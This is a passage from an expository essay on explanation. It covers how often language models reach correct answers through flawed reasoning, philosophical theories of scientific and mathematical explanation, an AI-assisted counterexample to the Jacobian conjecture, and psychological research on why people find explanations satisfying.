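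This suggests memorisation. If the model had seen a question and its answer during training, it could write the answer even when its working hadn't led to it. The team also gives reasons to doubt the main alternatives. The problems weren't easy for this model, which solved fewer than 20% of the competition-level ones on a single attempt, even with written reasoning. Blind guessing wouldn't do well either, since every answer in one of the competitions is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 64 different guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time.

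A model can make good guesses without remembering the answer. One competition question describes a game with a stack of tokens and asks for how many stack sizes up to 2024 the second player can force a win. The answer is 809, which is very close to two fifths of 2024. The model's candidates included 1012, 506 and 1518, which are a half, a quarter and three quarters of 2024, and also included 808 and 810. This looks more like trying simple fractions than remembering an answer.

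Mang and colleagues reply that if such shortcuts were the main explanation, the model should have done much worse on a question set whose answers include formulas and functions, yet it did about as well there. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the gap between 83% and 63%, which may exist because miracle steps are more common on problems whose answers are easier to estimate. The 83% also seems to come from few problems, since the table has only 21 solutions of this type.

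The team accepts that the link with memorisation is only a correlation. A stronger test would change the numbers in a well-known problem. If the model worked through the new numbers but still gave the old answer, that would be strong evidence that it had memorised the answer.

### What share of correct answers are flawed

Suppose that a share s of all solutions are sound, and that sound solutions always have correct answers. The remaining share, 1 − s, are flawed, and each of these has a chance g of being correct anyway. Correct answers then consist of the sound solutions, s, and the lucky ones, (1 − s)g. The share of correct answers that have flawed reasoning is therefore:

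(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

For example, Yeadon and colleagues labelled 237 physics solutions. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 had wrong answers, and 24 had correct answers but a false step. So s is 130/237, or 55%. Of the 107 flawed solutions, 24 had correct answers, so g is 24/107, or 22%. The formula gives 16%, the same as dividing 24 by the total of 154 correct answers.

When answers are easier to guess, g rises, and so does the share of correct answers that come from flawed reasoning. Suppose each physics question had offered four options, and every solver who went wrong had in effect picked one at random. About 21 of the 83 wrong answers would have been correct, making about 45 flawed solutions among 175 correct answers, or 26%. With only two options, the share would be about a third. Yeadon and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions to make lucky guesses less likely.

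The share also depends heavily on how many solutions are sound:

| Share of solutions that are sound | Flawed share of correct answers if g is 5% | If g is 25% | If g is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 20% | 33% |
| 20% | 17% | 50% | 67% |

In the middle column, flawed reasoning is equally likely to reach the correct answer in every row, but the share of correct answers that come from flawed reasoning rises from 3% to 50%. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of sound reasoning when the solver is weaker or, for the same solver, when the question is harder.

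### Why the published rates differ

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found correct answers with flawed reasoning across the models it examined. Other papers have measured something similar outside mathematics. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) studied models that reason from a supplied text, and *Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning in six languages. Reported rates range from about 1% to well over half.

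| Study | Models | What counts as flawed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | Three leading models of 2026 | At least one false step | 16% of correct answers |
| Mang and colleagues | Four leading models of 2025, on 32 selected questions | An error or gap in the method | 14% to 48% of correct answers |
| Advani | Three models from 2023 and 2024 with seven or eight billion parameters | An average step score below 0.8 | 50% to 69% of correct answers |
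| Pham and colleagues | Ten models | At least one step that the supplied text does not support | 49.5% of flawed solutions have correct answers |
| Ovalle and colleagues | Six models, in six languages | Reasoning that does not support the model's stated answer | 1% to 13% of all answers |

These rates don't all have the same denominator. The 49.5% from Pham and colleagues is the chance that a flawed solution reaches the correct answer, which is g in the formula. The comparable physics figure is 22%, not 16%. The figures from Ovalle and colleagues cover both correct and wrong answers, and mismatches were more common among the wrong ones. Based on their numbers, the mismatch rate among correct answers alone is at most about 9%. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, a study of puzzles in which a model works out a rule from examples, reports a mismatch in 38% of attempts, but that figure includes wrong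 answers with good reasoning.

The definitions of a flaw differ even more. The physics team did not count a plausible claim as an error just because the model hadn't proved it, but Mang and colleagues counted missing proofs and checks as flaws. These omissions make up more than half of the faults across their six types, so they would probably have found a much lower rate under the physics team's rule.

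Advani gives each step a score of 1, 0.5 or 0 and takes the average. A four-step solution with one wrong step scores 0.75 and counts as flawed, but a six-step solution with one wrong step scores 0.83 and passes, even if everything depends on that step.

Pham and colleagues call a step unfaithful if the supplied text does not support it, whether or not the step reports how the model got its answer. A true statement that the model knew from elsewhere can therefore count as a fault. Ovalle and colleagues ask only whether the reasoning leads to the stated answer, so a solution that reasons coherently from a false premise can pass.

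Mang and colleagues picked their 32 questions because the small model had solved each of them at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Flawed reasoning is known to work on these questions, so the leading models' rates on them are weak evidence of how they do on ordinary mathematics. GPT-5 had flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 of 26, and o4-mini in 12 of 25. The figure for o4-mini may be too high, because its solutions were so short that the graders sometimes couldn't tell whether its reasoning was valid. Pham and colleagues also chose difficult material, taking their test solutions from those on which AI judges had disagreed.

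AI graders also make errors. Human graders found flawed reasoning in 152 (38%) of 403 correct answers from Mang and colleagues' small model, while Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 185 (46%) of the same solutions. Advani's scores came from three AI judges.

Ovalle and colleagues removed the final answer from each solution and had a language model choose the option that the remaining reasoning supported. In a check on 24 solutions, the model chose the same option as people only 62.5% of the time, which makes a rate of 1% or 13% hard to trust.

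Comparisons within one study are safer, because the definition and the grader stay the same. All six models that Ovalle and colleagues tested had at least three times as many mismatches in Korean as in English. But the team translated the Korean reasoning into English before grading it, which may have caused some of the mismatches.

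## What an explanation needs besides true premises and a correct conclusion

The flawed solutions in those studies all contain a mistake or a gap, but an explanation can also fail without either. The pupil who said that 371 + 249 is even because 620 ends in 0 gave a sound argument, but it doesn't show why the sum had to be even. Philosophers of science have been trying since the 1940s to say what such arguments lack.

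### Hempel's account

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deriving it from laws of nature and the conditions at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* lists their requirements: the premises must be true, the event must follow from them, and at least one premise must be a law that the derivation can't do without. On this account, we can explain why a gas expanded by deriving its expansion from the law that all gases expand when heated at constant pressure and the fact that this gas was heated that way.

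The premise has to be a law because some generalisations are true only by accident. If everyone on a school board happens to be bald, we can deduce that a particular member is bald, but being on the board doesn't explain why he is bald. Hempel never found a satisfactory definition of a law, and philosophers still don't agree on one.

Hempel thought that a derivation gives understanding because it shows that the event was to be expected. He therefore required explanations based on statistical laws to make the event highly probable. This requirement is hard to accept because a dose of radiation can explain an illness that it rarely causes, as in the leukaemia case.

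Some derivations also meet all of Hempel's requirements but explain nothing. In one, a witch "hexes" some table salt by touching it with her wand. All hexed salt dissolves in water, this salt is hexed and is now in water, and so it dissolves. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the salt would have dissolved without the witch. The generalization about hexed salt has no exceptions, and it would also hold for any salt the witch hexed tomorrow. Excluding it on the grounds that it isn't a real law would therefore require the definition of a law that Hempel didn't have.

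The other case is a flagpole. If a pole has height h and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, then, because light travels in straight lines, the length of the shadow is

s = h / tan θ

With the sun at 40°, a 10-metre pole casts a shadow of about 11.9 metres, and deriving that length from the pole's height and the sun's angle explains why the shadow is that long. The same equation gives h = s × tan θ, so we can also derive the pole's height from its shadow. This is a good way to measure a flagpole, but it doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall, because someone chose that height.

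Both arguments give good reasons to believe their conclusions. Wesley Salmon observed that irrelevant premises do no harm in an argument but ruin an explanation.

### Causes, interventions and patterns

Salmon first proposed that a factor helps to explain an outcome only if it changes the outcome's probability. Salt in water is just as likely to dissolve whether or not anyone has hexed it, so the hex doesn't help to explain why it dissolves. But this test doesn't rule out explaining the flagpole's height by the length of its shadow, because a long shadow makes it more likely that the pole is tall.

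He later required an explanation to trace the causal processes that lead to the event. A causal process can carry a mark. A scuff on a baseball stays on the ball as it flies, but if someone changes the shape of a moving shadow with a second lamp, the change disappears as soon as the shadow moves on. In the flagpole case, the pole affects the shadow through the sunlight that passes it and reaches the ground, but no causal process runs from the shadow to the pole to determine the pole's height.

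But a process carries many features, and most of them don't matter to the explanation. In Christopher Hitchcock's example, a billiard cue leaves chalk on a ball as it sets the ball moving. The ball carries both the chalk and the momentum into its next collision, but only the momentum explains where the other ball goes. The hexed salt also becomes a problem again, because the wand touches the grains and might leave a trace that they carry into the water. In 1997 Salmon accepted this criticism and suggested combining causal processes with probabilities, but he didn't work out how.

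On James Woodward's account, a good explanation shows how the outcome would have differed under a range of interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes an intervention as a change to one thing that can affect the outcome only through that thing, as in a randomised experiment. If we leave the salt unhexed, it still dissolves, so the hexing doesn't explain why it dissolves. If we saw a metre off the pole, the shadow shrinks to about 10.7 metres, but if we shorten the shadow with a lamp, the pole stays the same height. The pole's height therefore helps explain the shadow's length, and not the other way round.

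This is the easiest of the repairs to apply, but it may favour detail too much. An account of every molecule in a gas would answer more questions about what would have happened than an account of its temperature and volume. Critics say that Woodward must always prefer the molecular account, even when we only want to know why the pressure rose. Woodward has replied that once we know the temperature and volume, further facts about the molecules make no difference to the pressure, so we lose nothing by leaving them out.

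Philip Kitcher tried to give an account of explanation that didn't rely on causes. In his view, science explains by deriving as many facts as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible, and a derivation explains only if its pattern belongs to the most economical set. One pattern covers why salt dissolves, whether or not it is hexed, so a separate pattern for hexed salt would add nothing. Similarly, one pattern derives the sizes of poles, mountains and animals from how they formed and what has happened to them since. A second pattern that derives sizes from shadows would add nothing to the first, and it couldn't replace the first because many things don't have the shadows it would need.

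But economy doesn't always determine which way an explanation should run. Newton's laws let us calculate the planets' positions next year from their positions now, and the other way around. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Eric Barnes pointed out that both calculations use the same laws and the same kinds of facts, so neither pattern is more economical. Yet we ordinarily think the present positions explain the future ones and not the reverse. Some philosophers would answer that fundamental physics gives no reason to prefer one direction. Kitcher can't give that answer, because he wanted his theory to account for our ordinary judgments about causes.

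### The loveliest explanation and the likeliest

So far the premises have all been true. Often, though, nobody knows yet which of several explanations is true, and people choose the one that would best explain the facts. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation.

Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, points out that the "best" explanation can mean either the likeliest, which is the one most probably true, or the loveliest, which is the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. Someone who says that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormative power" is almost certainly right but has told us very little.

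Lipton argues that scientists use an explanation's loveliness as a guide to its likeliness. He suggests that they look for explanations that cover more facts, make more precise predictions, describe a mechanism, or bring together things that seemed unrelated. A theory of inference has to say how scientists decide which explanation is likeliest, because saying only that they accept the one they think likeliest would be trivial.

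His main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who investigated childbed fever in a nineteenth-century hospital. Nearly all the women who caught it were in one of the two maternity wards, so Semmelweis asked why the fever struck that ward rather than the other, and set aside causes that affected both equally. Medical students examined women in the ward with more cases, often straight after performing autopsies, and he inferred that the students were infecting them. His hypothesis also explained why infections fell when he had the students disinfect their hands.

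Woodward (2024), in *Inference to the Only Explanation*, argues that how well a hypothesis would explain the facts is, with one limited exception, no guide to whether it is true. One reason to agree is that adding detail to a mechanism gives more understanding but also adds claims that could be false. For example, "The students carried something from the corpses on their hands" can't be more probable than "the students had something to do with it". A conspiracy theory may explain every odd fact about an event and still be very unlikely.

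Lipton knew that a critic could credit Semmelweis's success to a well-designed comparison. He answered that explanations scientists judge likely also tend to be lovely, which would be a strange coincidence if loveliness played no part in the judgment. But scientists could judge explanations this way and be mistaken. Loveliness seems to be a better reason for testing a hypothesis than for believing it. Semmelweis found the right hypothesis by asking what would explain the difference between the wards, but the reason to believe it was that the rival causes were the same in both wards and that disinfection worked.

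### Explaining with false assumptions

Hempel required an explanation's premises to be true, but scientists often explain things with assumptions they know to be false. The standard explanation of why compressing a gas raises its pressure is an example.

Imagine N molecules of mass m in a cubic box with sides of length L. A molecule that hits a wall at speed v and bounces straight back gives the wall a momentum of 2mv. It then crosses the box and returns, which takes a time 2L/v, so its average force on the wall is mv²/L. Adding up the molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure:

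P = N × (average of mv²) / V

Here V is the volume of the box and v is each molecule's speed towards or away from the wall. The temperature fixes the average of mv², so halving the volume at the same temperature doubles the pressure.

This derivation treats molecules as points that take up no space, don't attract each other and never collide. None of that is true of any gas. Following each molecule instead would be hopeless, because even a small container holds an enormous number of them. It would also leave out the important fact that countless other sets of paths would have produced the same pressure.

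Michael Strevens argues that the falsehoods in a good idealised model concern only things that make no difference to what it explains. When gas molecules collide, they swap momentum, but this doesn't change the overall spread of speeds, so the pressure is the same as if they had passed through each other. At ordinary pressures, the molecules also fill only a tiny part of their container. On Strevens's view, treating them as points conveys that their size doesn't matter here.

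This view also helps show where a model stops explaining. In nitrogen at room temperature and 1,000 atmospheres, the pressure is roughly twice what the formula gives, because the size of the molecules now matters. An ideal gas also never turns into a liquid, because it lacks the attraction between molecules that holds a liquid together. By the same test, Sommerfeld's formula for hydrogen's fine structure is correct but doesn't explain the fine structure, because he left out spin, which makes a difference.

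Catherine Elgin gives falsehoods a bigger role. She holds that understanding a subject can include "felicitous falsehoods", which scientists don't need to replace. A paint shop's colour card shows a colour that a wall can have. Similarly, the ideal gas displays a relation between pressure and volume that real gases share, though the ideal gas itself doesn't exist. Elgin also points out that Copernicus's theory gave a better understanding of the planets than the Earth-centred one, even though he was wrong to say that the Earth moves around the sun in a circle.

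The two views differ over whether we could remove the falsehood and still understand as much. It seems we could for the gas, by replacing the false statement that its molecules have no size with the true statement that their size hardly affects this relation at low pressure. Copernicus's circles are harder for Strevens to account for, because the shape of an orbit does affect where a planet appears in the sky. One can reply that the understanding came from the true part of the theory, that the planets go round the sun. Elgin's position is strongest where nobody knows how to separate the true part from the false.

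### Proofs that don't show why

Woodward's test doesn't apply directly to mathematics, because nobody can intervene to make 7 an even number. But mathematicians also distinguish between proofs that only show that a theorem is true and proofs that also show why.

Marc Lange discusses an example that uses the digits 1 to 9 on a calculator keypad. Typing the three digits of any row, column or diagonal forwards and then backwards gives a number such as 123321 or 159951. All 16 such numbers are divisible by 37. We could prove this with 16 divisions, but the result would still look like a coincidence.

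A different proof uses the fact that the three digits are always evenly spaced. Call them a, a + d and a + 2d. The number is then

111111a + 12210d = 1221 × (91a + 10d)

and 1221 is 33 × 37. Now it is clear why all 16 numbers behave alike. In Lange's view, a proof explains when the theorem has some striking feature, here that it holds for every line on the keypad, and the proof gets it from a similar feature of the set-up. This makes explanation depend partly on what people find striking, which Lange accepts but others may not.

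Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof uses a property that characterises something in the theorem, so that we can change that thing and see how the result changes. For example, suppose the square root of 2 were a fraction a/b. Then a² = 2b². When we break a square into prime factors, each prime appears an even number of times, so 2 appears an even number of times on the left and an odd number on the right, which is impossible. If we replace the 2 with 4, the right side also has an even number of 2s and the contradiction disappears, as it should, since the square root of 4 is 2. This is close to asking what would happen under an intervention. But Steiner's account doesn't fit every case. Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu found a proof about infinite series that the mathematician Alfred Pringsheim considered explanatory, although it lacks the kind of property Steiner requires.

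The flagpole's direction problem also arises in mathematics. A proof by induction shows that a statement holds for 1, and that if it holds for any number it holds for the next. Lange argues that if such a proof were explanatory, the case of 1 would help explain the case of 5. But we could also start by proving the case of 5 and work up and down from there, and then the case of 5 would help explain the case of 1. The two cases can't explain each other, and Lange sees no reason to prefer either starting point, so he concludes that proofs by induction generally aren't explanatory. One could object that counting starts at 1, which gives the usual proof a better claim to be explanatory.

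### Comparing correct proofs

Language models now write many correct proofs, so researchers can compare the quality of those proofs. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) does so with ProofRank, a set of 382 competition problems, using five measurable properties as stand-ins for quality.

| Property | How the team measured it | Highest-rated model |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | How much text a model can cut without changing the argument | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
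| Computational ease | Which of two proofs an AI judge thinks relies less on heavy calculation | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Cognitive simplicity | Which of two proofs an AI judge thinks is easier to follow | GPT-5.4 |
| Diversity | How varied the techniques are across a model's correct proofs, from four attempts | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Adaptivity | How often the model gives a correct proof by a technique it was asked to use | GPT-5.6-Sol |

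For the first four, Petrov and colleagues compared two models on a problem only when both had solved it correctly, with a complete justification. When they included incorrect solutions, the ratings of the five most accurate models fell in 18 of 20 cases, because wrong proofs often look short and simple.

The quality of correct proofs varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about 3.5 times as much as its arguments needed. Adaptivity correlated closely with accuracy, since it counts only correct proofs. The other four properties had rank correlations with accuracy of only 0.2 to 0.4, where 1 would mean the same ranking. Qwen3.5-397B solved 29.3% of the problems but rated well on computational ease, apparently because it looked for more elegant ideas in geometry instead of calculating.

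The team claims that a higher rating is always better only for adaptivity. A short proof, for example, may suit an expert but be hard for a student to follow. The stronger of two instructions to be brief also lowered the models' accuracy by a median of 10.9 percentage points, because the models left out steps that the proof needed.

None of the five properties is whether a proof shows why its theorem holds, which is what Steiner and Lange were after. An AI judge might well find 16 short divisions easier to follow than the algebra about evenly spaced digits. If Lange is right, a proof by induction could be concise, light on calculation and easy to follow, and still not show why the theorem holds. ProofRank can help someone find a model whose proofs are pleasant to read, but finding out which proofs explain would take a different test.

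### A counterexample that looked like a miracle

On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the same day. Alpöge said in the announcement that Akhil Mathew had prompted the question and that work by Claude Fable, an AI system, had led to the counterexample.

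The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to calculate a new point from each point. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, points that are close enough together always land in different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, no two points, however far apart, land in the same place, and another polynomial map can undo the first.

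The counterexample is a map in three dimensions. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who can multiply polynomials can check this. The mathematician Terence Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that the counterexample looks like a "massive miracle" when stated this way. For a map of this size, the determinant could have had 1,329 terms besides the constant (Tao mistakenly writes 1,299). The map's three polynomials have at most 120 adjustable coefficients each, so there is no obvious reason why all those terms should be able to vanish, yet they do.

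Tao then gives an explanation in more geometric terms, which starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The same cubic can come from three different pairs:

(x − 1)(x² − 5x + 6) = (x − 2)(x² − 4x + 3) = (x − 3)(x² − 3x + 2)

So we can't tell from the product which pair we started with, and no map can undo the multiplication. But if we already know roughly which pair it was, we can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor after a small change to the cubic, because its roots, 1, 2 and 3, move only slightly. (Tao adds a condition that keeps the two factors from sharing a root and rules out multiplying one by a constant while dividing the other by it.) This shows why nearby points can land in different places while distant points land in the same one.

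Tao's pairs form a curved three-dimensional space inside a five-dimensional one, but the conjecture is about ordinary three-dimensional space, so the remaining step is to turn one into the other. Tao shows by calculation that polynomials can do this. At the critical point, the calculation depends on the equations bc = 1 and b²c = 1 having only one solution, b = c = 1, although equations of their degrees can have as many as six. Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why the step works.

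In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show that a few simple properties account for which combinations of variables appear in the map, but they do not explain why those combinations have the coefficients they do.

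## Why wrong explanations can satisfy people

Tao noticed that one step in his own account of the counterexample was still unexplained. People often miss gaps like that, because an explanation can feel complete when it isn't. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of understanding, and people can have it about a false explanation but not about a true one. People show actual understanding by what they can do, such as saying how a flagpole's shadow would change if the pole were shorter.

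The philosopher J.D. Trout argued in 2002 that the feeling of understanding is a poor sign that an explanation is accurate. He traced part of that feeling to two biases. People are overconfident about what they know, and once they have heard how something turned out, they tend to think they could have predicted it. A false explanation can benefit from both biases as easily as a true one. Astronomers who thought the sun went round the Earth presumably felt that they understood the sky. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists today may be open to the same mistake.

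Satisfaction with an explanation could still be a useful guide to whether it is right, if the features that produce the satisfaction are usually found in correct explanations. Much of the research therefore looks at what those features are and whether explanations that have them are more likely to be right.

### How a zipper works

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people judge their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants first learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 things, including zippers and can openers, and then wrote out step by step how four of them work. After that they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

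People rated their understanding lower after they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for the plots of films, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found the illusion for devices again in three studies with 607 people. They preregistered the studies, recording their plans in advance.

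In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had 240 people rate how well they understood six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. Ratings for the explained device fell by an average of about 0.3 standard deviations of the change in ratings, which is fairly small, but ratings for the other five fell as well. Because ratings often fall the second time anyway, two further experiments compared people who wrote an explanation with people who only copied out a text. Explaining one thing still lowered people's ratings of how well they understood others. For instance, after trying to explain a zipper, they reported knowing less about how snow forms.

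After trying to explain a zipper, people become less confident that they understand snow, too. The usual account, that explaining a zipper shows people the gaps in what they know about zippers, can't fully explain this. The drop seems to be partly a general loss of confidence, so its size doesn't measure how much anyone knows about a particular device. Still, the drop suggests that people's first ratings did not come from running through the explanation in their heads, so their confidence in an explanation may rest on something else until they try to state it.

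One possible reason is that people mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not to learn about radio waves. A person who can use the speaker may therefore feel that they know how it works. People may also think they already know things they could easily look up.

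Explaining a policy has not reliably made people's political views less extreme, though some researchers hoped it would by showing them how little they understood the policy. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two later papers that failed to reproduce the original result.

### One disease or two

People often like explanations that use few causes. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) studied this in four experiments with made-up diseases. In one example, an alien has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only purple spots. The question is whether the alien has Tritchet's syndrome or both of the other diseases.

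When all else was equal, people preferred the single disease to the pair of diseases. In later experiments, Lombrozo told participants how common the diseases were, and sometimes made the pair more probable than the single disease. Many still chose the single disease. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) report in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* that people switched only when the pair was at least ten times as probable, though other accounts of the experiments put the figure at four. People who chose the single disease when it was unlikely later overestimated how common it was.

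Whether the simpler explanation is the better bet depends on the numbers. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an explanation once the symptoms are known:

P(explanation given symptoms) = P(symptoms given explanation) × P(explanation) / P(symptoms)

Suppose that each disease always causes its symptoms and that nothing else does. Both explanations then make the alien's symptoms certain, so the first term is 1 for each, and P(symptoms) is the same for both. All that matters is how common each explanation was to begin with. If a share t of aliens have Tritchet's syndrome, a share m have Morad's disease and a share h have a Humel infection, and the diseases strike independently, the odds in favour of the single disease are roughly

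t / (m × h)

Here is what that means for a population of a million aliens, ignoring the few who have all three diseases:

| Rate of Tritchet's | Rate of each of the others | Aliens with Tritchet's | Aliens with both others | More probable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 100 | One disease, by 100 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 100 | One disease, by 10 to 1 |
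| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 100 | Neither |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 | 100 | 400 | Two diseases, by 4 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 | 10,000 | Two diseases, by 100 to 1 |

When the three diseases are equally common and all are rare, the single disease is much more likely than the other two together, because multiplying two small probabilities gives a much smaller one. Preferring the single disease becomes a mistake when t is less than m × h. In the fourth row, a doctor who always diagnosed the single disease would be wrong four times out of five.

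The calculation also assumes that having one disease doesn't make the other more likely. Suppose half of the aliens with Morad's disease also have a Humel infection. In the second row, 5,000 aliens would then have both, and the pair would be five times as probable as Tritchet's syndrome instead of a tenth as probable. Real illnesses often occur together, so counting causes can mislead even a doctor who knows how common each one is.

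A preference for simplicity may therefore be a sensible habit that people carry too far. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) suggest that people who don't know the disease rates may assume that diseases are rare, which makes having one more likely than having two. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* similarly concludes that people use simplicity to estimate probabilities when they lack clear information about them. This would fit Lipton's view that loveliness guides judgments of likeliness. But the habit doesn't excuse people who were given the rates and still chose the less probable explanation.

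People may have difficulty partly because they have to combine the rates. Shimojo, Miwa and Terai (2020), in *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?*, gave 221 Japanese students similar cases but told them how often the two diseases occurred together, so they didn't have to multiply. The number of diseases then had no detectable effect on how probable the students thought the diagnosis was. But the students judged each diagnosis separately instead of choosing between two, which may also have reduced their preference for the simpler one. In a second experiment, instruction about the structure of explanations increased the effect of simplicity.

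Scope, the number of facts that an explanation covers, did affect the students' estimates. It is often a good guide. If a disease explains two symptoms that would otherwise be unconnected, they are usually better evidence for it than one symptom would be.

The students also relied on scope when it had no bearing on probability. In one version, a doctor had found a single symptom. One disease caused only that symptom, while another also caused a second symptom, which the doctor lacked the equipment to check. The students thought the second disease was less probable, and the effect was large. But if the diseases are equally common and both always cause the first symptom, they remain equally probable until someone checks for the second. Perhaps the students treated a symptom that the doctor couldn't check as one that the patient didn't have.

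### When people want more causes

People sometimes prefer complex explanations to simple ones. In 2017, Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues asked real questions, such as why China's population had not fallen after 35 years of the one-child policy. One answer was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural families. Another was that people were living longer and wealthier couples could pay the fine. People preferred an answer that gave all of these reasons to one that gave only some of them.

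The extra claims can make the longer answer more complete, though not more likely to be true. A birth rate has many causes, and someone trying to understand it may reasonably want to know more than one. In the alien case, however, one disease was enough to explain everything.

Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event. They gave 286 people stories, such as one about a university having a great year, with either one piece of good news or three. On a nine-point complexity scale, people expected a satisfying explanation to rate 5.59 for the longer story and 4.95 for the shorter one. Another 253 people read stories with two pieces of news. They expected a more complex explanation when one piece was good and the other bad (5.67) than when both were good or both were bad (5.15).

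These expectations are fairly reasonable, since three facts may well need more explaining than one. The researchers also had 201 people write their own explanations. Judges rated the explanations of longer stories as more complex, but these contained almost the same number of causes as the explanations of shorter stories, an average of 1.29 compared with 1.26. The writers had mostly said more about each cause.

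When 523 other people rated some of these explanations, they found the more complex ones more satisfying, even for simple events. Each extra point of complexity raised satisfaction by 0.52 points for complex events and by 0.24 for simple ones. So people seem to match complexity to the event, but they also like more complex explanations in general. This general preference is harder to defend, because an explanation can become more complex without becoming better supported.

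Results can also appear to conflict because studies differ in how the causes fit together. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults chose between a simple and a complex explanation. They favoured the simple one most strongly when the complex one had two causes with separate effects, as in the alien case. The preference was weaker when two causes had to combine to produce a single effect, and it reversed under a third arrangement.

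### Explanations with added neuroscience

*The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) tested whether irrelevant information makes an explanation more satisfying. The study used 18 findings from psychology. One was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it, which is called the "curse of knowledge". A good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less. A circular one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding.

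Some versions also said that brain scans had linked the effect to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. This adds nothing to either explanation, because all thinking happens somewhere in the brain, and knowing where doesn't tell us why people misjudge each other.

The ratings came from 81 people without training, 22 students taking a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the circular ones. The added neuroscience made the circular explanations more satisfying to the untrained people and the students, but not to the experts. The experts found the good explanations less satisfying with the neuroscience than without it.

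For a while it was unclear whether the result could be replicated. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, wrote that most attempts to replicate it and a related finding about brain images had failed. In their own experiments, people judged a brain study sound when its result agreed with what they already believed, and criticised the same study when it didn't. *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* found little evidence that brain images are especially persuasive, and pointed out that the 2008 experiments had not tested images.

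Later evidence supports a modest effect of the added text. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild but statistically clear effect on laypeople. In the paper's own preregistered study, 430 people rated explanations from −3 to 3. Adding neuroscience raised the ratings given by people with less expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise increased.

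Expertise did less to help people spot circular explanations. Participants in the online study rated good explanations 0.89 on average and circular ones 0.20, a small gap given that the circular ones explained nothing. Väth and colleagues found no significant evidence that the gap grew with expertise, and some experienced academics gave circular explanations two or three points. Only 84 participants had a doctorate or an academic post in neuroscience or a related field, so the study could have missed a difference. An earlier study by Hopkins and colleagues found a much wider gap among experts, who rated good explanations 1.53 and bad ones −0.66. Experts seem less impressed by irrelevant neuroscience, but they may not always notice when the rest of an explanation explains nothing.

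The effect also depends on the topic. For years, Väth's team ran a classroom version with the curse of knowledge as its only topic, testing 887 students in total. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's rating from 0.83 to 0.28, on a scale from −2 to 2, and barely changed the circular explanation's rating. In the online study, ratings differed about as much between topics as between good and circular explanations, so a result from one or two topics is weak evidence about explanations in general.

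### Jargon, length and labels

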